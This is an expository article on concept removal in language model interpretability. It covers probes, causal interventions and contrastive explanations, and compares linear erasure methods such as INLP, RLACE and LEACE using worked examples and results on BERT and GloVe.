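# Concept removal as a contrastive explanation of language model predictions

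## Probes, interventions and contrastive questions

Concept removal tests which properties of a text a language model relies on when it makes a prediction. The model represents text as vectors (lists of numbers), and a simple classifier can often detect from those vectors whether a noun is plural or whether a biography describes a woman. To find out whether the model relies on such a property, researchers edit the vectors until the classifier fails, run the rest of the model on the edited vectors, and compare the predictions before and after. The method belongs to interpretability, the attempt to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its ideas of what a cause is and what an explanation should look like come from philosophy.

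### From text to a prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Most current models are transformers, which revise these vectors in a series of layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each layer adds to the vector from the layer below in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After several layers, the vector for "bank" can differ depending on whether the sentence is about money or rivers. The vector at a given layer is the model's *representation* of the token or, in a model that classifies whole texts, of the text.

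The last step turns the final representation $h$ into scores. The model has a weight vector $w_i$ for each possible output $i$, and the score for that output, called its *logit*, is the dot product $z_i = w_i \cdot h$. In a model that predicts words, the outputs are the tokens of its vocabulary. In a classifier that guesses people's jobs from their biographies, they are occupations. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

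$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The ratio between two outputs' probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between their logits, since $p_a/p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$. An output whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the remaining logits are.

### Encoded is not the same as used

Barez and colleagues define a concept broadly, as a reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts, including units that people have no word for. Concept removal requires training a classifier, so *concept* here has a narrower meaning: a property for which labels exist, such as gender, part of speech or grammatical number.

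The classifier is called a *probe*. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe that receives the vectors for "The cat meows for dinner" one at a time and should answer determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. A linear probe for a concept with two values computes $w \cdot h + b$ and answers, say, "plural" if the result is positive and "singular" otherwise. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. Nonlinear probes can find patterns that a linear probe misses, and there is some reason to expect such patterns, especially in the earlier layers, because neural networks are themselves nonlinear. However, a flexible probe may learn to identify the concept itself, even if the language model has not. John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to recognise objects in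 photographs. Nobody concludes from the network's success that the camera had learned to recognise objects.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how large this problem is. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every occurrence, so the labels meant nothing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%.

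ELMo could not have relied on the random tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after it was trained. But its vectors encode the identity of each word, and a probe with enough labelled examples can memorise whichever label is assigned to a word. A probe can therefore predict a label accurately even if the model does not use that label.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise the design of the control in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so they argue that the task rewards pure memorising and does not resemble language. This is a fair objection to how the control measures what a representation encodes, but it does not help show whether the model uses that information. Researchers still use controls of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving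 Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to probes on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with random labels that depend on a position in the model's chain of reasoning instead of on a word.

Ravichander and colleagues give more direct evidence in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They trained some models on data where the task required a property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject, and others on data where it did not. They also trained the word vectors from scratch, so nothing carried over from earlier training. Probes found the property about equally well in both groups.

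A concept is *encoded* if a probe can predict it from the representation, and *used*, or relied on, if the model's predictions causally depend on it. Barez and colleagues list several ways in which a concept can be encoded without being used. The probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Amnesic Probing* that a successful probe is not evidence for or against use.

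When a probe predicts a concept no better than chance, Elazar and colleagues conclude that the model cannot be using that information. Barez and colleagues warn that the concept may still be present, since the probe may be too simple to find it. This warning seems right for linear probes.

### Causes as things one can change

To show that a model uses the information it encodes, a researcher needs a test for causes. This literature relies on the philosopher James Woodward's test, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if changing $X$ in the right way would change $Y$. A barometer shows why the change must be made in the right way. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm very well. But if someone moves the needle by hand at random times, this doesn't affect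 the weather, and the correlation disappears.

Woodward calls a change of the right kind an *intervention* and gives four conditions for it. First, the intervention alone must fix the value of $X$. Second, it must not affect $Y$ except through $X$. Third, it must not be caused by anything that affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. Fourth, the other causes of $Y$ must keep their values, except those on the path through $X$. The second condition rules out the placebo effect. If patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, rather than because of the drug in it, then giving them the pill does not count as an intervention on the drug.

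For a language model, $X$ is the concept and $Y$ is the prediction. A probe shows a correlation between vectors and labels, like the correlation between a barometer's reading and the weather. To intervene, we would change the concept, hold everything else in the input fixed, and record what the model predicts.

Editing the text sometimes works for changing or removing a concept, but often it doesn't. One can replace "she" with "he" in a biography, but a first name or a women's college may still reveal the person's gender, and rewriting those changes more than gender. Part of speech can't be edited this way at all, because there is no way to rewrite "She ran home" so that "ran" stops being a verb, or has no part of speech, while the rest of the sentence stays the same.

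Elazar and colleagues therefore intervene later in the model's computation, using a method they call amnesic probing. They let the model compute its representation of "ran", delete the part-of-speech information from that vector, and pass the result to the layer that predicts words. This also avoids searching through individual neurons, where the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. The deletion must still meet Woodward's conditions. If it damages the vector in other ways, it will change predictions whether or not the concept matters, much as the pill did.

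### Why this rather than that

Even if the test shows that a concept is a cause of a prediction, the concept may be a poor explanation. A prediction has many causes, and which of them answers a person's question depends on the alternative they had in mind.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrates this with a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India and not other countries. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey that brought this work to the attention of computer scientists, uses Lipton's terms *fact* for the event that happened and *foil* for the alternative that did not. The psychologist Denis Hilton, whom Miller cites, held that when people explain an event, they always explain why it happened in one case and not in another.

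People often leave the foil out of a why-question. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door and is told that she was hot. This answer is good if the foil is leaving the door shut, but useless if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because being hot would have led her to do that too.

Philosophers disagree about what a cause must do to explain a contrast. David Lewis proposed that it must be a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, Lewis once went to Monash University rather than Oxford, and the invitation from Monash meets this condition because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Lipton replies that the invitation would meet the condition even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, though it would then not explain the contrast. Lipton instead requires an actual difference, in which a cause on the side of the fact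 has no counterpart on the side of the foil. This resembles a controlled experiment, where two cases differ only in the suspected cause.

Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes one view that all explanation is contrastive, another that no scientific explanation is, and a third that the dispute is merely about language. Concept removal does not depend on the first view being true. It is enough that people often ask contrastive questions and that such questions are easier to answer, since the answer can leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common.

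*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to a classifier that assigns occupations to short biographies. In one example, Dr. Ismaili has 25 years of experience, is affiliated with a medical centre, and has specialties that include oral and maxillofacial surgery. The model predicts dentist. The title "Dr.", the medical centre and the specialty all help explain why it predicts dentist rather than accountant, because accountants seldom have any of them. The title and the medical centre don't help explain why it predicts dentist rather than surgeon, since a surgeon would have both, and the word "surgery" if anything favours surgeon. The remaining evidence for dentist over surgeon is that the specialty concerns the mouth.

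Lipton's account does not quite fit this question, because it works best when there are two actual cases to compare, and the question concerns a single biography. But a classifier also computes a logit for surgeon from that biography, so the foil's score can still be compared with the fact's.

### Projection

To delete a concept from a vector, or to isolate the part of the vector that separates a fact from a foil, we have to split the vector. The standard method is *projection*, which we can illustrate in two dimensions.

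Draw an arrow from the origin to the point $w = (2, 1)$, and let this be the direction that a probe for grammatical number has learned, with $b = 0$. Now take the representation $h = (3, 4)$. Its probe score is $w \cdot h = 10$, so the probe answers "plural". The vector $h$ is the sum of two pieces, $(4, 2)$, which lies along $w$, and $(-1, 2)$, which is at right angles to it. Throwing away the first piece leaves $(-1, 2)$, whose probe score is zero. In general the edited vector is

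$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

A second representation, $(-5, 0)$, has a probe score of $-10$, so the probe classifies it as singular. The same deletion also moves it to $(-1, 2)$. The two vectors were on opposite sides of the probe's boundary and are now identical, so the probe can no longer distinguish them. The deletion moves every vector in the plane onto the line through the origin perpendicular to $w$. That line is the *null space* of the probe, the set of all vectors $v$ for which $w \cdot v = 0$. Repeating the deletion changes nothing, because a vector on the line has no component along $w$.

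Deleting one direction from a two-dimensional representation removes half of its dimensions, but a real representation has hundreds or thousands, and deleting one leaves the others unchanged. The reverse operation keeps only the component along a chosen direction. Jacovi and colleagues do this with the direction that separates the fact's weight vector from the foil's, a step known as the contrastive projection.

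### Two contrasts

Terms like "contrastive" and "counterfactual" can refer to two different comparisons. One is between the model's predictions with and without the concept, and the other is between the fact and the foil. Miller distinguishes them by whether the imagined change is to a possible cause, as when the concept is removed, or to the outcome, as when a foil is named. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that writers on explainable AI often conflate the two.

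As an invented example of how they combine, suppose the concept is whether a biography mentions a medical workplace, and removing it changes the logits as follows.

| Occupation | Logit with the concept | Logit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 5 | 3 |
| Surgeon | 4 | 2 |
| Accountant | 1 | 1 |

The *logit margin* is the logit of the fact minus the logit of the foil. With accountant as the foil, removing the concept of a medical workplace lowers the margin from 4 to 2, so dentist goes from being about 55 times as probable as accountant to about 7 times. With surgeon as the foil, the margin is 1 before and after the removal. The medical workplace is therefore part of the reason the model predicted dentist rather than accountant, but not part of the reason it predicted dentist rather than surgeon, even though removing it lowered the logit for dentist by 2.

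## Removing a concept with a linear projection

Comparing a model's logits with and without a concept requires representations that lack the concept. Removing the direction of a single probe is rarely enough, because a new probe trained on the edited vectors may still detect the concept along another direction.

The aim is therefore to ensure that no linear probe can predict the concept more accurately than a rule that ignores the vectors and always gives the most common label. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) calls this *linear guarding*. Replacing every vector with zeros would achieve it, but would also erase all other information. The difficulty is removing the concept while keeping as much of the rest as possible.

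### A representation with two coordinates

A made-up example makes the methods easier to compare. Let the concept $Z$ be $+1$ for plural words and $-1$ for singular words, each with probability $1/2$. Let $X_2$ be another feature, independent of $Z$, with mean 0 and variance 1. The representation is $h = (X_1, X_2)$, where $X_1 = Z + X_2$, so the first coordinate mixes the concept with the other feature. At the point $(2, 1)$, for instance, both $Z$ and $X_2$ are 1.

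The best probe for $Z$ computes $X_1 - X_2$, which equals $Z$, so its weight vector is $(1, -1)$. Because $X_2$ averages to zero in both classes, the plural words have mean $(1, 0)$ and the singular words have mean $(-1, 0)$. The class means therefore differ along $(1, 0)$, which is not the probe's direction. The probe subtracts the second coordinate to cancel the $X_2$ in the first, even though the second coordinate alone contains no information about $Z$.

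### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe to predict the concept, projects the vectors onto the probe's null space, and repeats both steps on the result until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Each probe is trained only on what the earlier projections left, so its direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The whole series is therefore equivalent to a single projection. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

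Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe, a set of word vectors in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. They used the 7,500 words whose vectors leaned most towards "he", the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear classifier distinguished the male-leaning from the female-leaning words without error. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, although a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these vectors.

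The two-coordinate example gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. INLP first deletes the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, which moves $(2, 1)$ to $(1.5, 1.5)$. Every point lands on the diagonal, where both coordinates equal $X_2 + Z/2$. This value still correlates with $Z$, so a new probe can predict $Z$ from it and INLP runs a second round. The only direction left is the diagonal, and deleting it moves every point to $(0, 0)$. This removes $X_2 as well, although deleting only $(1, 0)$ would have removed $Z$ and kept $X_2$. The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore a poor guide to how many directions a concept takes up.

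### Mean projection

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead proposed mean projection, which deletes only the direction $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ between the means of the two classes, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. In the example this is the first axis, so $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. A concept with $n$ values needs $n - 1$ such deletions.

One explanation for INLP's inefficiency is the classifier it used, a support vector machine. This classifier looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, so its direction depends mainly on the points closest to the gap. Points deep inside each class have little or no influence and may still be easy to separate after that direction is removed, whereas a mean takes all the points into account.

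On the GloVe words, mean projection removed gender information about as well as INLP while deleting far fewer directions. A linear classifier labelling words as male-leaning, female-leaning or neutral scored 34.1% after mean projection and 34.9% after INLP, compared with about 33% for guessing. Mean projection also changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

INLP did better than mean projection on one test that seems unrelated to gender, which measures how closely the similarity between word vectors matches people's ratings of how similar the words are. The correlation was 0.489 for INLP and 0.373 for mean projection. This gain is surprising because INLP deletes more information. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reproduced it by adding random deletions after mean projection, so it had nothing to do with gender.

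This side effect may be welcome to someone who only wants less biased word vectors, but it spoils a test of what a model relies on. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) object to INLP for this reason in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and propose replacing it with mean projection or LEACE.

### A game between a probe and a projection

Another way to avoid needless deletions is to search for the projection that hurts probes most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set this up as a game with two players. One chooses the weights $\theta$ of a probe to make its prediction error small, and the other chooses a projection $P$ to make the error large:

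$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n} \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta \cdot P h_n\big)$$

Here $h_n$ is the $n$-th representation, $y_n$ is its concept label, $\ell$ measures the error, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that delete $k$ directions. The researcher picks $k$, ideally the smallest value at which the probe does no better than guessing. INLP optimizes only the probe in this game. It finds the best probe and deletes its direction, even if deleting another direction would have made probes in general less accurate.

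If the probe is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution, which is to delete the direction of the covariance between the representation and the concept. For a concept with two values, this is the direction between the class means, so the solution is the same as mean projection.

For classifiers such as logistic regression, Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact formula. The obstacle is that the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so small steps from one projection towards another leave the permitted set. Their method, RLACE, therefore enlarges the set to include all such averages. These are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, a set known as the Fantope. RLACE then alternates between three steps:

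1. Adjust the probe slightly to lower its error.
2. Adjust the matrix slightly to raise the error.
3. Move the matrix to the nearest point of the Fantope.

In practice the result is close to a true projection. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* carries the game over to some nonlinear probes.

Ravfogel and colleagues compared RLACE with INLP on short biographies labelled with gender and occupation. They used vectors from BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, and retrained the occupation classifier after each edit.

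| Edit | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. RLACE brought gender prediction down to that level by deleting one direction, whereas the first round of INLP made almost no difference. INLP reached it after 100 deletions, but occupation accuracy fell by seven percentage points. On the GloVe words, one direction was also enough for RLACE, while INLP had not reached chance after 20. At least for linear probes, this contradicts the earlier conclusion that gender takes up dozens of directions.

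Ravfogel and colleagues also applied RLACE to small greyscale photographs of faces, treating the pixels as the vector. After they deleted one direction for "glasses", a linear classifier detected glasses less than one percentage point better than guessing. But everyone in the edited photographs, including people who had worn no glasses, now had something like sunglasses. Linear removal makes a concept's values indistinguishable to a linear probe, and it can do this by giving every example the same value, so the concept may still be present in the edited picture or sentence.

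### When linear probes fail

Mean projection, RLACE's exact solution for regression and the two-coordinate example all involve the class means. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* why the means matter: under convex losses, no linear classifier can outperform a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same mean representation.

They define *linear guardedness* in terms of a probe's expected loss rather than its accuracy. For a concept with $k$ values, let $Z_i$ be 1 if the example belongs to class $i$ and 0 otherwise. A linear probe computes a score for each class, $b + Ah$, where $b$ is a vector and $A$ a matrix. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the label. It must be convex, meaning that the loss at the average of several sets of scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.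 The representation satisfies linear guardedness if, for every convex loss, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which outputs the same scores for every vector.

Their theorem is that three conditions are equivalent:

- The representation satisfies linear guardedness.
- All classes have the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with every class label $Z_i$.

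If all classes have the same mean $\mu$, no linear probe can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss on each class is at least the loss at its average scores for that class. Because the probe is linear, those average scores are its scores at the class mean, which are $b + A\mu$ for every class. The probe's expected loss is therefore at least that of a constant guess that always outputs $b + A\mu$.

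For the converse, suppose that a constant guess is best under cross-entropy. The best constant guess assigns each class $i$ a probability equal to its frequency $p_i$. It is also a linear probe, one with $A = 0$. If no linear probe does better, then no small change to $A$ can lower the loss, so the slope of the loss at $A = 0$ must be zero. For the weights that belong to class $i$, this slope is

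$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i - Z_i)\,h\big] = p_i\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{class } i]\big)$$

Because $p_i$ is not zero, the mean of class $i$ must equal the overall mean. The covariance between $h$ and $Z_i$ is the same expression with its sign reversed, so it is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

Let $\Sigma_{hZ}$ be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of $h$ and the class labels. Multiplying every representation by a matrix $P$ changes these covariances to $P\Sigma_{hZ}$, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P\Sigma_{hZ} = 0$, meaning that $P$ maps every column of $\Sigma_{hZ}$ to zero. With $k$ classes, this requires deleting at most $k - 1$ directions. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, Belrose and colleagues needed to delete only 17. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately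 than a rule that always guesses the most common tag.

The theorem is about expected loss, not accuracy, so when there are outliers, a linear classifier can still be accurate on a linearly guarded representation. Suppose a representation has a single coordinate. Nine plural words have the value 1 and a tenth has $-9$, while nine singular words have the value $-1$ and a tenth has 9. Both means are 0, so linear guardedness holds, but a classifier that predicts "plural" for positive values and "singular" for negative ones is right for 18 of the 20 words. A probe trained with a convex loss does not find this rule, because its loss on the two outliers would be too large.

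Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out the same weakness in mean projection and suggest replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a point with many examples on every side of it. But finding this median in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation. On the gender data, accuracy fell to chance after the means were made equal, so outliers seem to have mattered little there. It is still sensible to report the accuracy of newly trained probes rather than rely on the theorem alone.

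Guardedness is also a property of a whole dataset and may not hold within a subset. *Null It Out* warns that a linear classifier may fail to predict gender across all biographies but still succeed on those of nurses.

### LEACE

Many matrices satisfy $P\Sigma_{hZ} = 0$, including the one that turns every vector into zeros. Belrose and colleagues look for the one that changes the representations least, as measured by the mean squared distance between each vector and its edited version. The solution is an explicit formula, which they call least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

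$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\, Q\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

In this formula $\mu$ is the mean of all the representations, $W$ is a matrix that whitens them, $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and $Q$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{hZ}$. The edit has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean and apply $W$, which stretches and squeezes the cloud of vectors until it has the same variance in every direction and its coordinates are uncorrelated.
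2. **Project.** Delete the directions in which the class means now differ, using an ordinary orthogonal projection.
3. **Unwhiten.** Apply $W^{+}$ to restore the original stretching, and add the mean back.

In the whitened space, perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The part of a vector that remains after the deletion therefore cannot help linearly predict the part that was deleted, so no linear reconstruction could bring the edited vectors closer to the originals.

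For a concept with two values the formula becomes simpler. Let $c$ be the covariance between $h$ and $Z$, and let $w$ be the weight vector of the least-squares probe for $Z$. As long as the coordinates of $h$ are not redundant,

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w \cdot (h - \mu)}{w \cdot c}\, c$$

The edit uses the probe to measure how much of the concept a vector contains, then subtracts that amount along the direction between the class means. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps, and mean projection uses the class-mean direction for both.

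In the two-coordinate example, $\mu = (0, 0)$, $c = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, -1)$. For the point $h = (2, 1)$, both $w \cdot h$ and $w \cdot c$ equal 1, so LEACE subtracts $(1, 0)$ and gives $(1, 1)$. In general, it subtracts $X_1 - X_2$, which is exactly $Z$, from the first coordinate and leaves $(X_2, X_2)$.

The formula requires no gradient descent. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE ran roughly 100 times faster than RLACE. LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit, and RLACE came close. LEACE needs concept labels only for fitting, so it can also edit unlabelled vectors. If labels are available during the edit, a variant moves each class's mean directly onto the overall mean, which generally changes the vectors even less.

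### Why the smallest edit is oblique

Both *Ravfogel* methods delete directions with orthogonal projections. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a given line or plane, which is the usual argument for using one. But linear guardedness determines only which directions the projection must delete (its null space), not which line or plane the edited vectors end up on (its range).

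In the example, mean projection and LEACE both move points horizontally, because both must delete $(1, 0)$. Mean projection moves them to the vertical axis, where the first coordinate is 0, and LEACE moves them to the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. Since $X_1 = Z + X_2$, the second coordinate partially predicts the first, so replacing $X_1$ with $X_2$ changes the points less than replacing it with 0. LEACE changes the first coordinate by $Z$, which has a mean square of 1, while mean projection changes it by $X_1$, which has a mean square of 2.

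This projection is called *oblique* because it moves points at a slant to the line where they land. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The least-change projection is orthogonal only in special cases, such as when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Belrose and colleagues show that the same projection is optimal even if the measure of change weights some directions more heavily than others. This matters because ordinary distance treats all directions equally, while later layers of a model can be more sensitive to some than to others. The weights don't change the optimal projection because finding the best value for each edited coordinate is a separate regression problem. For small edits, a weighted distance can approximate many other measures of change, so we don't need to know in advance which directions the later layers are most sensitive to.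 The approximation is less reliable for large edits.

Oblique projections can also make vectors longer, as when LEACE moves $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$. An orthogonal projection that deletes directions through the origin never does this. When Belrose and colleagues edited every layer of a language model in turn, the vectors at some layers grew until the computation failed. They solved the problem by using a weighted average of LEACE's matrix and an orthogonal projection matrix. The average still achieves linear guardedness because both matrices turn $\Sigma_{hZ}$ into zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

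### Preserving the task

LEACE keeps the overall edit small but does not prioritize the information a particular task needs. If the concept and the task are correlated, removing the concept can also reduce performance on the task. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use LEACE to measure this interference. They measure how far a probe for one concept outperforms a constant guess, remove another concept, and calculate what share of that advantage disappears. When they reduced the overlap between the unwanted concept and the task before applying existing removal methods, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by about 22 percentage points on average, and a similar amount of the unwanted concept was still detectable.

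Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, build the protection into the projection itself. Their method, SPLINCE, keeps LEACE's requirement that the edited representation have zero covariance with the concept. It adds a requirement that the covariance with the task label $Y$ stay exactly as it was:

$$P\,\Sigma_{hZ} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P\,\Sigma_{hY} = \Sigma_{hY}$$

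SPLINCE changes the representations least among the projections that meet both requirements. No such projection exists if the concept and the task covary with the representation along the same direction, since $P$ would have to both delete and preserve that direction.

Suppose that in the two-coordinate example $Y$ has the same positive covariance with $Z$ as with $X_2$. Then $X_1$, the sum of $Z$ and $X_2$, has twice as much covariance with $Y$ as $X_2$ has. SPLINCE must preserve these covariances after removing $Z$, and only $X_2$ remains, so it replaces $X_1$ with $2X_2$. The point $(2, 1)$ does not move, and the mean squared change over all points is 2.

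The choice between these projections may not matter if one retrains the final classifier after the edit. Holstege and colleagues prove that if this is done without any penalty on large weights, the classifier's predictions are the same for all projections with the same null space. In the example, the representation becomes $(0, X_2)$ after mean projection, $(X_2, X_2)$ after LEACE and $(2X_2, X_2)$ after SPLINCE. All three contain the same information, so a retrained classifier can adjust its weights to compensate for the differences.

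A test of what a model relies on keeps the model's weights fixed. Suppose the model's score for some output is $X_1$. The following table compares a plural and a singular word that both have $X_2 = 1$.

| Edit | Score for the plural word, (2, 1) | Score for the singular word, (0, 1) | Mean squared change over all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| LEACE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
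| SPLINCE | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three edits give the two words the same score, but that score differs between edits. With mean projection, the plural word's score appears to depend entirely on number, and the singular word's score not at all. With SPLINCE, the reverse appears true. LEACE changes both scores by 1, the amount $Z$ contributed to each. It is accurate here because a linear probe can recover $Z$ perfectly, and it would be less accurate if the probe confused $Z$ with a correlated feature.

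SPLINCE is suitable for making a classifier stop using gender while still recognising nurses. It is less suitable for measuring how much the classifier used gender, because by design it scales up other features to replace the concept's contribution to the task. A small drop in task performance may therefore reflect this replacement rather than a lack of reliance on gender. A large drop is more informative, because SPLINCE preserves the linear relationship between the representation and the task label, so the loss of that relationship cannot explain the drop.

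## Inferring use of a concept from the damage its removal does

If removing a concept from a model's representations makes the model worse at predicting words, the model presumably relied on that concept. Elazar and colleagues based amnesic probing on this inference and tried the method on BERT.

INLP removes each concept by deleting the directions of one probe after another. In the main experiments, this edit comes after BERT's last layer, so only the step that scores words follows it.

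Elazar and colleagues measure the change in BERT's predictions in two ways. Word-prediction accuracy is the share of words for which the model's top choice is correct. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distribution over words before and after the edit:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{\tilde{p}_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$ before the edit and $\tilde{p}_i$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it can be positive even when accuracy does not change. Suppose only two words are possible and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Accuracy is unchanged because the correct word is still the top choice, but the divergence is about 0.23.

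BERT learned to predict masked words, and Elazar and colleagues tested it with and without the mask. Without the mask, the input includes the word to predict, so the task is close to copying, and BERT gets 94.12% of words right. With the mask, it must rely on context alone and gets 56.98% right. Most of the figures that later work cites come from the unmasked tests. They concern how BERT reproduces a word it has received, which may depend on different information than predicting a missing word.

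### Two controls

Almost any large edit will make a model worse, whatever the edit removes. Elazar and colleagues therefore compare the damage from removing the concept with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. If the random deletion does at least as much harm, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the concept.

The other control addresses information that INLP deletes along with the concept. A word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so removing the role may also remove some information about position. Elazar and colleagues give the correct (gold) label back to the model by appending 32 numbers to each edited vector, with a different set for each value of the concept, and then retrain the output layer. If accuracy returns to its original level, the loss of the concept is enough to explain the damage.

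This second control is rather lenient. Retraining with the labels appended and nothing deleted raised accuracy on unmasked words by three to four points, so a return to 94% is not quite a full recovery. A retrained layer can also adapt to altered vectors, so recovery shows that the other information is still in the vectors, but not that the original layer could still use it. For masked words, the gold label may supply information that BERT never had, since a probe could predict a masked word's coarse part of speech only 84.4% of the time. After Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech and restored the label, accuracy on masked words reached 66.49%, almost ten points higher than before.

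### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties. Coarse part of speech has 12 tags, such as noun and verb, and fine part of speech has 45. A dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. Named-entity labels mark the names of people, places and other things. The last two properties mark whether a word begins or ends a phrase. The table gives the results for unmasked words. Accuracy before the edit was 94.12% for the first three properties and 94.00% for the others, which come from a different dataset.

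| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after removal | After random deletion | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 93.53% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
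| Phrase start | 85.12% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 83.09% | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest positive case. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by less than five. The divergence was 3.21 after the removal and 0.36 after the random deletion.

Phrase boundaries are the clearest negative case. Probes found them with accuracies of 85% and 83%, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing them slightly improved word accuracy, by about a third of a point at most. This is good evidence that BERT's output layer does not need the phrase boundaries encoded in the vectors it receives, but Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used them. With masked words, removing phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6 of 12.

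The dependency result is very weak evidence, although Elazar and colleagues count dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, and INLP needed 738 directions to remove the labels. Deleting that many random directions also ruined the model. Both accuracies are near the minimum, so we can learn little about grammar from the five-point gap between them. Restoring the gold label still left accuracy 20 points below the original, so INLP must have deleted a lot besides dependency labels. With masked words, INLP used 820 directions, more than the space contains. Neither INLP nor the random deletion left anything of the vectors, and both gave 4.67% accuracy.

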